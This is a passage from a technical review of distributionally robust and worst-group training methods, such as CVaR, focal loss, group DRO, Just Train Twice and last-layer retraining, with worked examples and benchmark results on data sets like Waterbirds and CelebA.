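CVaR and the chi-square ball would leave all the weights as they were. A fixed temperature thus becomes milder as a model improves.

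### Fewer tasks, noisier steps

Uneven weights make a batch less informative. At level 0.9, only ten tasks in a batch of 100 contribute gradients, but the program has to compute all 100 losses to find them. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves an upper bound on the variance of the CVaR gradient that is inversely proportional to the product of the tail fraction and the batch size. Training on the worst 10% therefore takes a batch ten times as large to get the same bound as averaging over all tasks, the same factor as in measuring the tail.

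The small-sample bias of measured CVaR also affects training. Suppose the ten losses in the example are equally common in a large pool of tasks, so that the true CVaR at 0.9 is 4.0. In a batch of ten, the estimate is the highest loss, and about 35% of such batches contain no task with a loss of 4.0. The estimate averages 3.19 with 10 tasks per batch, 3.45 with 20, and 3.76 with 100.

The estimate is too low on average for every set that Levy and colleagues studied. For CVaR, they show that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(tail fraction × batch size). For a chi-square penalty, it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/(batch size).

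In their experiments, the bias did much less harm than these bounds allow. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, once on ImageNet and once on 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. With most batch sizes above ten, training ended close to the best possible objective value. The batch estimate was too low, but the parameters that minimized it were close to those that minimized the true objective. With a batch size of ten and a chi-square penalty on the digits, however, training never came within 2% of the best value.

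Levy and colleagues also tried an estimator that removes nearly all the bias by occasionally drawing a much larger batch, but its gradients were so noisy that the biased batches worked better. Using the whole data set at every step worked but was slower. With the chi-square penalty on ImageNet, it took 380 minutes to come within 2% of the best value, compared with 16.5 minutes for batches of 5,000.

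DRO reduced the loss on the worst subgroup of digits by 17.5% to 27% compared with ordinary training, while average performance barely worsened. On ImageNet, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about four points and average accuracy fell by about one.

Exponential weights have a similar problem, because the sum in their denominator runs over all the tasks. Li and colleagues keep a running estimate of the tilted loss, update it with each batch, and use it to scale the weights. Their worst-case error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the losses divided by the temperature. For losses from 0.2 to 4.0 at temperature 1, that factor is about 2,000. Their programs took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training.

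Larger batches cannot make up for a shortage of data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) study sets of allowed weights in which the penalty on a large weight grows with its *k*-th power. For the chi-square ball, *k* is 2, and the error in the worst-case objective shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, as it does for an ordinary average. At *k* = 1.5, which allows larger weights, the guaranteed rate is only about 1/n^(1/3), so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four. They prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

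### Training neural networks this way

The convergence guarantees of Levy and colleagues assume convex losses, which neural networks do not have. Recent theory drops this assumption but gives weaker guarantees. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, alternately update the parameters and the inner variables, such as the weights in DRO. To reduce noise, they use small batches to correct an earlier gradient estimate instead of computing a new one from scratch at each step. Their method provably reaches a point where small changes to either set of variables bring almost no improvement, but a much better network may exist elsewhere.

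The number of gradient computations this takes depends on the shape of the inner problem. In plain DRO, the objective is linear in the weights. For N training cases and a tolerance ε, the bound is of order √N/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as many gradient computations. This matches the best earlier result in the paper's comparison. A chi-square penalty gives the inner problem a single rounded peak, which improves the bound to √N/ε². A penalty therefore has a computational advantage over an unrestricted search for the worst case, as well as a statistical one.

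There is no theory yet for choosing the set, level or temperature. Duchi and Namkoong call this an open question. As a rule of thumb for prediction problems, they suggest sorting the training data by the value to be predicted, cutting them into five equal groups and holding out a fifth of each. They then choose the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. In their simulations this worked well even when the group that mattered was quite unlike the five used for tuning.

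All four kinds of weights can only change how much each task already in the training data counts. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, can also include unobserved cases, but they are harder to compute with. Chen and colleagues extend this idea to data from a different kind of space and show that CVaR and group DRO are special cases of their set. So far they have tested it on small synthetic problems, such as clustering.

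## Does training on the hardest examples help, and what if they are mislabelled?

Researchers have trained object detectors on hard examples since at least the mid-1990s. A detector that slides a window across a photograph may examine 100,000 patches of background for every object. Most of these patches show sky, grass or wall, and a partly trained detector already gets them right. Each still has a small loss, and together these losses can outweigh those from the few objects and confusing patches.

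The traditional remedy is hard negative mining. The researcher freezes the detector, collects background patches that it misclassifies as objects, adds them to the training set and trains again. Pausing training this way takes too long to be practical for a deep network, which needs hundreds of thousands of small updates. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore selected new hard examples for every update and called the method online hard example mining.

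### Picking 128 regions out of 4,000

Each update starts with a forward pass over all the candidate regions in two images. This takes fairly little computation, because the network produces one map of visual features per image and runs only its final layers separately for each region.

The program then takes the region with the highest loss, deletes lower-loss regions that largely coincide with it (a shared area above 70% of the combined area), and repeats this with the remaining region that has the next-highest loss. Without this step, near-copies of one difficult region could fill the batch. The 64 remaining regions with the highest loss in each image go through the final layers again, and only these produce gradients. With the larger of the two networks tested, an update took 1.00 seconds instead of 0.57.

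On PASCAL VOC 2007, a test with 20 classes of everyday objects, hard example mining raised mean average precision (mAP) to 69.9%, from 67.2% for a detector trained on batches of 128 randomly drawn regions, a quarter of them objects. mAP measures how well a detector finds the objects in each class without raising false alarms. Training on batches of 2,048 regions without selecting the hard ones gave 68.7%, so roughly half the gain came from using more regions and the rest from concentrating on the hard ones.

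Mining also gave the lowest average loss over all training regions, including the easy ones it mostly skipped. Focusing on the hardest regions conflicted little with lowering the average loss here, because the network could learn almost nothing new from the thousands of easy background regions. Precision rose in 18 of the 20 classes and fell in the other two, by 3.4 points for aeroplanes and 2.5 for sofas. For potted plants, the worst class, it rose from 33.4% to 39.9%.

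The best-known scores from this work are 78.9% mAP on VOC 2007 and 76.3% on VOC 2012, both records in 2016. They combine mining with additional training images, several image sizes and repeated refinement of the predicted boxes. With only the additional images, mining raised the scores from 70.0% to 74.6% on VOC 2007 and from 68.4% to 71.9% on VOC 2012.

### Softer ways to favour hard examples

Hard example mining ignores a region completely if it just misses the cut. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the regions and shrank the losses of the easy ones:

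$$\mathrm{FL}(p)=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and a larger γ puts more emphasis on hard examples. At γ = 2, the extra factor divides the loss by 100 when p is 0.9 but only by about 1.2 when p is 0.1.

Suppose an image has 10,000 easy regions with p = 0.9 and ten hard ones with p = 0.1. Under cross-entropy, the easy regions have a total loss of 1,054 and the hard ones 23, or 2% of the whole. Under focal loss the totals are 10.5 and 18.7, so the hard regions account for 64%.

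On COCO, a more difficult detection test, the same network scored 36.0 with focal loss and 32.8 with the best version of hard example mining that Lin and colleagues tried. Putting more emphasis on hard examples could also lower the score. With a smaller network, it fell from 34.0 at γ = 2 to 32.2 at γ = 5.

Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, proposed minimizing the mean of the k largest losses. For a batch of n examples, this mean is the batch's CVaR at level 1 − k/n. They trained linear classifiers on eight small data sets and chose k using validation data. With the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, the average test error was lower than with ordinary training on seven of the data sets (16.76% rather than 20.46% on Monk, for example) and the same on the eighth.

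Training on the examples with the highest losses can reduce the average error because ordinary losses also penalize correct answers given with less than full confidence. With an ordinary loss, a linear classifier may misclassify a small cluster of points if that raises its confidence on a large one, and the top-k loss removes the gain from doing so. Training on only the single highest loss gave worse results than ordinary training did on all eight data sets, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to noise and outliers.

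### When half the tail is wrong

A high loss can mean that an example is hard but learnable, but it can also mean that the label is wrong, that the answer can't be predicted from the input, or that the example is an outlier unlike anything the model will meet in later use. Lin and colleagues themselves point out that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors.

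Suppose a two-class training set has 1,000 images: 900 easy ones, 50 hard ones, and 50 easy ones with the wrong label. In ordinary training, the mislabelled images get 5% of the weight. CVaR at level 0.9 trains only on the 10% of images with the highest losses. If those are the hard and mislabelled images, each group gets 50% of the weight, and the 900 easy images that would counteract the wrong labels get none.

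This can change which model ranks first. In the table, a confident model gives the true class a probability of 0.98 on easy images and 0.6 on hard ones. A hedging model gives it 0.8 and 0.4, so it misclassifies every hard image. The mislabelled images look easy, so the confident model gives their wrong label a probability of 0.02, while the hedging model gives it 0.2.

| | Confident model | Hedging model |
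|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled images | 100% | 94.7% |
| Mean loss | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 2.21 | 1.26 |
| CVaR at 0.9 after removing the highest 5% of losses | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The confident model has a lower mean loss and does better on both easy and hard images, but the hedging model has a lower CVaR because its loss on mislabelled images is smaller.

Fan and colleagues give two conditions for avoiding such failures in two-class problems, assuming unlimited data and a classifier that can take any form. The tail must be at least as large as the error rate of the best possible classifier. The right decisions are guaranteed if the tail also exceeds the lowest achievable average loss, scaled so that an undecided prediction has a loss of 1. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and everything else is predictable, the tail must be at least 5%. The guarantee requires a tail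 above 10% for the hinge loss, a common alternative to cross-entropy, and above about 29% for the logistic loss. A 10% tail is therefore not guaranteed to work with either loss, though it may still do so.

Few-shot tasks make the problem worse, because one wrong label can spoil a whole task. If 5% of images are mislabelled, about 23% of 5-way 1-shot support sets contain at least one wrong label. The worst 10% of tasks could then all have mislabelled support sets. This matters for hard task mining, which applies the same kind of selection to tasks.

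### Discarding the highest losses first

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proposes removing the small fraction of examples with the highest losses from each batch, then computing CVaR or a chi-square objective on the rest. The last row of the table above shows the result of removing 5%, and the confident model again scores better.

Zhai and colleagues' evidence that outliers were the problem came from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original 5,049 training records, two forms of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training and fluctuated from epoch to epoch. The researchers then trained a model, removed the 200 records with the highest losses, and repeated this five times. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining records. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO's performance dropped sharply again, while ordinary training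 was barely affected.

The flipping experiment is more convincing than the removal experiment. Removing the fifth of records with the highest losses also removes people who are merely hard to predict, so the improvement does not show that the removed labels were wrong.

They also tested the method on CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of faces, and on CivilComments, where it was to recognize toxic online comments. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

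| Data set | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.83 | 68.22 | 69.11 |
| CelebA | 53.94 | 66.44 | 72.17 |
| CivilComments | 64.62 | 63.90 | 68.00 |

Discarding helped in all three cases, though the gain on COMPAS was under a point and the margins of error on CivilComments overlap. It also made training steadier: on CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, though it was only 0.7 with ordinary training. Plain CVaR also lowered average accuracy on CelebA from 95.01% to 82.83%.

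These results relied on using group labels in the validation data to choose the best saved model and settings. Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to choose without these labels, which is a serious limitation for a method meant for cases where the groups are unknown.

The fraction to discard is also hard to set. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when 0.5% of each batch was discarded, and fell with larger fractions. Zhai and colleagues suggest this is because about 0.5% of the data is noise. Another possible reason is that the smallest group makes up only 0.8% of the data, so a stronger filter could remove much of it. In Waterbirds, the 56 images of waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training set, so a filter that drops the worst 5% could drop them all.

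*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes the algorithm for lacking a convergence guarantee and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. The filter discards the examples with the highest losses under the current model, and these may be good examples if the model already fits the outliers.

### Subtracting the loss that no model can avoid

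Another approach is to minimize the highest regret over the groups, as in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022). A group's regret is the model's loss on that group minus the lowest loss that any available model could achieve on it.

In their example, one group's value is always 0.1, and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict the same number for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

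| Prediction | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO picks 0.6, which greatly increases the constant group's loss and only slightly reduces the random group's. Minimizing regret picks 0.3, because most of the random group's loss is unavoidable.

Minimizing regret can also lead to a bad choice. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three models and two groups. The first model has losses of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second. The second model's losses are slightly above 0.5 and 0.4, and the third's are 0 and 1. The third model's zero becomes the benchmark for the first group, so the regret rule picks the first model despite its loss of 0.9 on the second group. DRO picks the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider the better choice.

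A more recent result strengthens the case for regret in linear regression. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, prove that DRO's excess loss can be much higher than necessary, by a factor that depends on the number of dimensions. Minimizing the worst-case regret achieves the best possible rate. The two approaches do equally well as the shift in the data becomes very small.

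The lowest achievable loss is hard to find in practice. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes the basic procedure, which is to train a separate model on each group and subtract its loss. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) estimate these minimum losses during training and show that the resulting bias stays under control for convex losses.

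Subtracting the lowest achievable loss does not help with individual wrong labels, because a flexible network can memorize a single example and bring that loss close to zero, leaving almost nothing to subtract. The same can happen with a small group or a few-shot task, unless the researcher measures the lowest loss on separate data.

### Hard or wrong?

Methods for handling label noise often give high-loss examples less weight, as a negative tilt does. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) does this by replacing the maximum in DRO's inner problem with a minimum. Cross-entropy produces its largest gradients on examples whose given label has low probability under the model. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) proposes two losses that remove or reverse this gradient when an example appears mislabelled.

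There is also evidence that training with extra weight on high-loss examples can work even when some labels are wrong. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) changed 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained ensembles of classifiers in this way. These ensembles did better on clean out-of-distribution test sets than ensembles that gave extra weight to random examples or used no DRO.

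The proposed explanation is that mislabelled examples have erratic losses during training, while examples from under-represented groups have consistently high losses. This is plausible if the labelling errors are random. It is less likely to hold if annotators keep making the same mistake, such as labelling one species as another, because those losses would also be consistent.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea of discarding some examples before training on the worst ones to models that predict survival times. Its main measure is the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. In a simulation, 8% of the training data came from a minority group and 2% were outliers. Training on the worst 10% was unstable, but discarding 5% first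 made it stable. The worst group's C-index was then about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for a standard model.

With breast cancer data and artificial outliers, the worst group's C-index for linear models was 0.501 with standard training, 0.574 with DRO and 0.613 with the new method. On a second medical data set, the scores were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, but these differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. The new method also predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the standard model on that data set. Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, which Zhai and colleagues could not do satisfactorily. But Kim and colleagues created the outliers by reversing the predicted risks of high-risk patients, which tends to produce the large losses that such a filter can catch.

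All these methods use a model's behaviour to infer why a loss is high, and they can be wrong. Where people can check the labels, the images with the highest losses are a good place to start. In the example with 1,000 images, checking the 100 with the highest losses would find all 50 errors.

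## How are models trained for their worst group?

If people have labelled the groups in advance, training depends less on guessing why an individual loss is high. It compares the average loss of each group, and a few wrong labels barely change the average of a large group. Wrong labels still matter in small groups, since one mislabelled image out of 56 is nearly 2% of the group. Researchers developed the main methods on ordinary classifiers, but a group can also be a kind of few-shot task.

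### Three data sets with a misleading clue

The 4,795 training images in Waterbirds fall into four groups:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Sagawa and colleagues matched the background to the bird in 95% of the training images. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time in training but wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land.

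The validation images, used to choose settings, and the test images show each type of bird equally often on land and on water, which gives a better estimate of accuracy on the rare combinations. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training data. They acknowledge that tuning would be noisier if the validation set were as unbalanced as the training set.

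They also used two data sets in which the misleading clue was already present. In CelebA, the blond-hair data set, most of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175 in the training set, that contain a negation word but whose second sentence follows from the first.

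### How the weights move

To keep training stable, the group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues shifts weight gradually towards the worst group. For each update, the program picks a group *g* at random, with equal probability for every group, and draws an example from it. It then uses the example's loss ℓ to change the group's weight and the network:

$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell},\qquad q\leftarrow\frac{q}{\sum_h q_h},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta)$$

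The first step raises the group's weight exponentially with the loss, and the second rescales all the weights so they add up to one. The third is an ordinary gradient step multiplied by the group's new weight. η_q and η_θ are step sizes. In practice, the program uses small batches instead of single examples.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and η_q is 0.5. The first update draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2.0, which multiplies that group's weight by e¹, or 2.72. The second draws a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, which multiplies that group's weight by only 1.05.

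| Group | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 25.0% | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Landbirds on land | 25.0% | 17.5% | 18.2% |
| Landbirds on water | 25.0% | 17.5% | 17.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 25.0% | 17.5% | 17.3% |

The first gradient step is multiplied by 0.475 and the second by 0.182, so the hard example would move the network more even if its gradient were not larger.

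These weights depend on the sum of all past losses, unlike exponential weights with a fixed temperature. If the losses stayed at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the other groups, the weight of waterbirds on land would reach 69% after two draws from each group and 94% after four. A lasting difference in loss therefore moves nearly all the weight to the worst group, as the objective requires. That group's weight starts to fall only when other groups have higher losses.

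The algorithm's running time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5% for the same number of passes through the data. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that its error shrinks like 1/√T after T updates. The bound on the error grows slightly faster than the number of groups, so doubling the number of groups can require more than four times as many updates for the same guarantee.

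### Why regularization decides the result

Sagawa and colleagues first trained networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. Under both ERM and group DRO, accuracy on the worst training group was at least 99.0%. This left almost no loss for the group weights to multiply, a problem earlier work had also found with fixed weights.

They then tried two kinds of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The first was an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They raised the multiplier from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping, for which they trained the image networks for one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds or 50 for CelebA, and the language network for three passes instead of 20.

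The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data set and training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
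| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM when a network fits its training data. This matches their results on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even with standard training.

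Regularization alone made ERM worse for the rare groups on both image data sets. When a network cannot fit every example, ERM leaves the errors in the rare groups, where they add least to the average loss. With the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7% for ERM and 97.5% for group DRO. A strong L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

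The often-quoted gain of 10 to 40 points comes from comparing the best-tuned version of each method. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI, while average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. Comparing the best-tuned versions is fairer than comparing the early-stopped ones in the table, where the gain on Waterbirds is 79 points mainly because early stopping greatly lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy.

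*Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization with Minimax and Constrained Lower-Level Problems* (2026) reports the same dependence on regularization. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 42.0% with a weak L2 penalty and 85.4% with a strong one. The paper's new method, which nests one optimization problem inside another, reached 86.1% even with the weak penalty. Its average accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 94.8% for group DRO.

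### Equal sampling and extra help for small groups

A simpler method is to sample every group equally often and keep the group weights fixed. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, this method reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, which was most of the gain on both. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, slightly worse than ERM. Groups can still differ in difficulty, and equal sampling does not adjust to their losses.

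For convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the highest loss is 0.6 under group DRO and 1.0 under any fixed weights.

Group DRO has another weakness: it minimizes the worst training loss, while small groups tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add a term that depends on the group's size n_g:

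$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\left\{\text{average training loss of group }g+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

At C = 2, the best setting for Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore keeps prioritizing the small group after that group's training loss has fallen below that of the others.

This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse as a result, so C needs tuning.

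The group labels do not have to match the misleading clue exactly. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Training with these groups gave 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct group labels and 37.8% with ERM.

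### Using a first model's mistakes

Labelling the group of every training example can be expensive. For toxic online comments, for example, someone has to record every demographic identity that each comment mentions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's errors to find the examples that need more weight:

1. Train a model with ERM for a limited number of passes and list the training examples it misclassifies.
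2. Train a second model from the start, with several copies of each listed example and one copy of every other example.

The first model must stop training before it fits every training example, because the list of examples it gets wrong would then be empty. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked best.

Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues report, the Waterbirds list contained about 257 images. It included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, about 69 of the landbirds on water and about four of the 3,498 landbirds on land. More than half, about 136 images, were waterbirds on water. Their background is not misleading, but waterbirds make up only 23% of the training data.

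These extra images helped. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each listed image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86%, so the benefit came mainly from the mix of groups rather than the particular images.

Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Just Train Twice closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than that of the method with the highest average accuracy on each data set.

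CVaR training also gives more weight to high-loss examples, but its worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for Just Train Twice. One difference is that CVaR picks new examples at every update, while Just Train Twice uses a fixed list. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the examples CVaR selected, compared with 19% of the fixed list. When Liu and colleagues instead updated that list during training, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 passes and 88.6% with updates every 50.

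Just Train Twice still needs group labels on the validation data to choose the length of the first training run and the number of copies. When Liu and colleagues chose all settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. ERM did better, at 72.6% and 47.2%, when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy.

A small number of labels can be enough. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. These images have balanced backgrounds, whereas a random sample of 119 training images would contain only one or two waterbirds on land. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that having so few examples from a group makes the choice of settings unreliable.

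### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO and Just Train Twice train the whole network for the worst group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show that this is often unnecessary. They trained a network with ERM on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% on the same birds against plain grey. The network could recognize the birds, but it relied too much on the background when one was present.

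A neural network classifier computes a list of features from an image, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. The method of Kirichenko and colleagues, deep feature reweighting (DFR), changes only this combination:

1. Train the network with ERM, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take the validation data, keep all examples from the smallest group and pick equally many from each other group.
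3. Fit a new last layer to these examples. Repeat with other balanced selections and average the ten resulting layers.

The only setting to tune is the strength of a penalty that reduces the new layer's reliance on unhelpful features. Once the features are computed, fitting the layer takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for 1.2 million images.

The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent, from the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues.

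| | ERM | Just Train Twice | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels needed | None | Validation data, for tuning | Validation data, for fitting and tuning | Training and validation data |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 72.6 / 78.6 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
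| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

DFR roughly matches group DRO on three data sets and falls three points short on MultiNLI. The ERM baseline matters when comparing such results, because its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 60.0% in one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues and 74.9% in this comparison. Group DRO's results have varied less. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 90.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

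On Waterbirds, DFR also benefits from training on the validation set, which has well over 100 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. This advantage has little to do with the last layer. Another baseline trains the whole network on the same number of images from each group. This leaves only 224 training images on Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy is 89.1%. The network starts from weights trained on ImageNet, so it already has useful features.

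Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer can help even when the new data are not fully balanced. They found that it helped mainly because groups were better balanced in the new data than in the original training data. When the balance was the same, retraining did not improve on ERM. Their experiments did not support their initial hypothesis that the way features cluster during training explained the benefit.

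Their explanation also covers automatic feature reweighting, which uses held-out data without group labels. It weights each example by its class and by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label. At γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one from the same class with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues conclude that the method works because it indirectly balances the groups. It would also give more weight to mislabelled examples, and Waterbirds is known to contain some.

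*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calculates which training examples should count more when refitting the last layer. This requires estimating how changing each example's weight would affect the fitted model, which takes a lot of compute for a whole network but is manageable for one layer.

DFR cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the harder picture was a small colour photograph and the digit always matched the label in training, retraining the last layer could not fully recover the information in the photograph. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, retraining came close to the best possible accuracy.

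In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the training examples into two halves according to how well their features match their labelled class, then train the network to have similar losses on both halves, without using group labels. They save several versions of the network during training, because the best one before the last layer is retrained may not be the best one afterwards. They then fit a balanced last layer to each version and keep the combination of network and last layer with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

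Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, against 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same group labels. Most of the gain came from CivilComments, and the earlier results came from differing experimental set-ups. In a controlled test, worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted was 78.9% when the split was computed from the network's own features and 69.0% when it was computed from another network's. After refitting, both versions scored between 90% and 91%.

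### When the data inside a group change

Group DRO protects against changes in the mix of groups, but it assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Before each update, its method changes every training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for moving it too far. It then computes the group losses from the changed examples and updates the group weights exponentially, as in group DRO.

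They tested this on census records by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the six groups paired one of three racial categories with one of the two income levels. All education levels were equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the natural proportions of each level. The average in the table gives every group equal weight.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
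|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Group DRO with changed examples | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Most of the improvement over ERM came from using groups. Changing the examples added 5.2 points to worst-group accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points across ten runs. The new method's advantage over group DRO was larger when Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%. Worst-group accuracy was then 60% to 63% for the new method and about 40% to 45% for group DRO. These figures use the best penalty setting for the new method, and group DRO has no such setting to choose.

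### Worst-group training with private data

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person. At the common setting ε = 1, replacing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a very small allowance. The standard training method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum.

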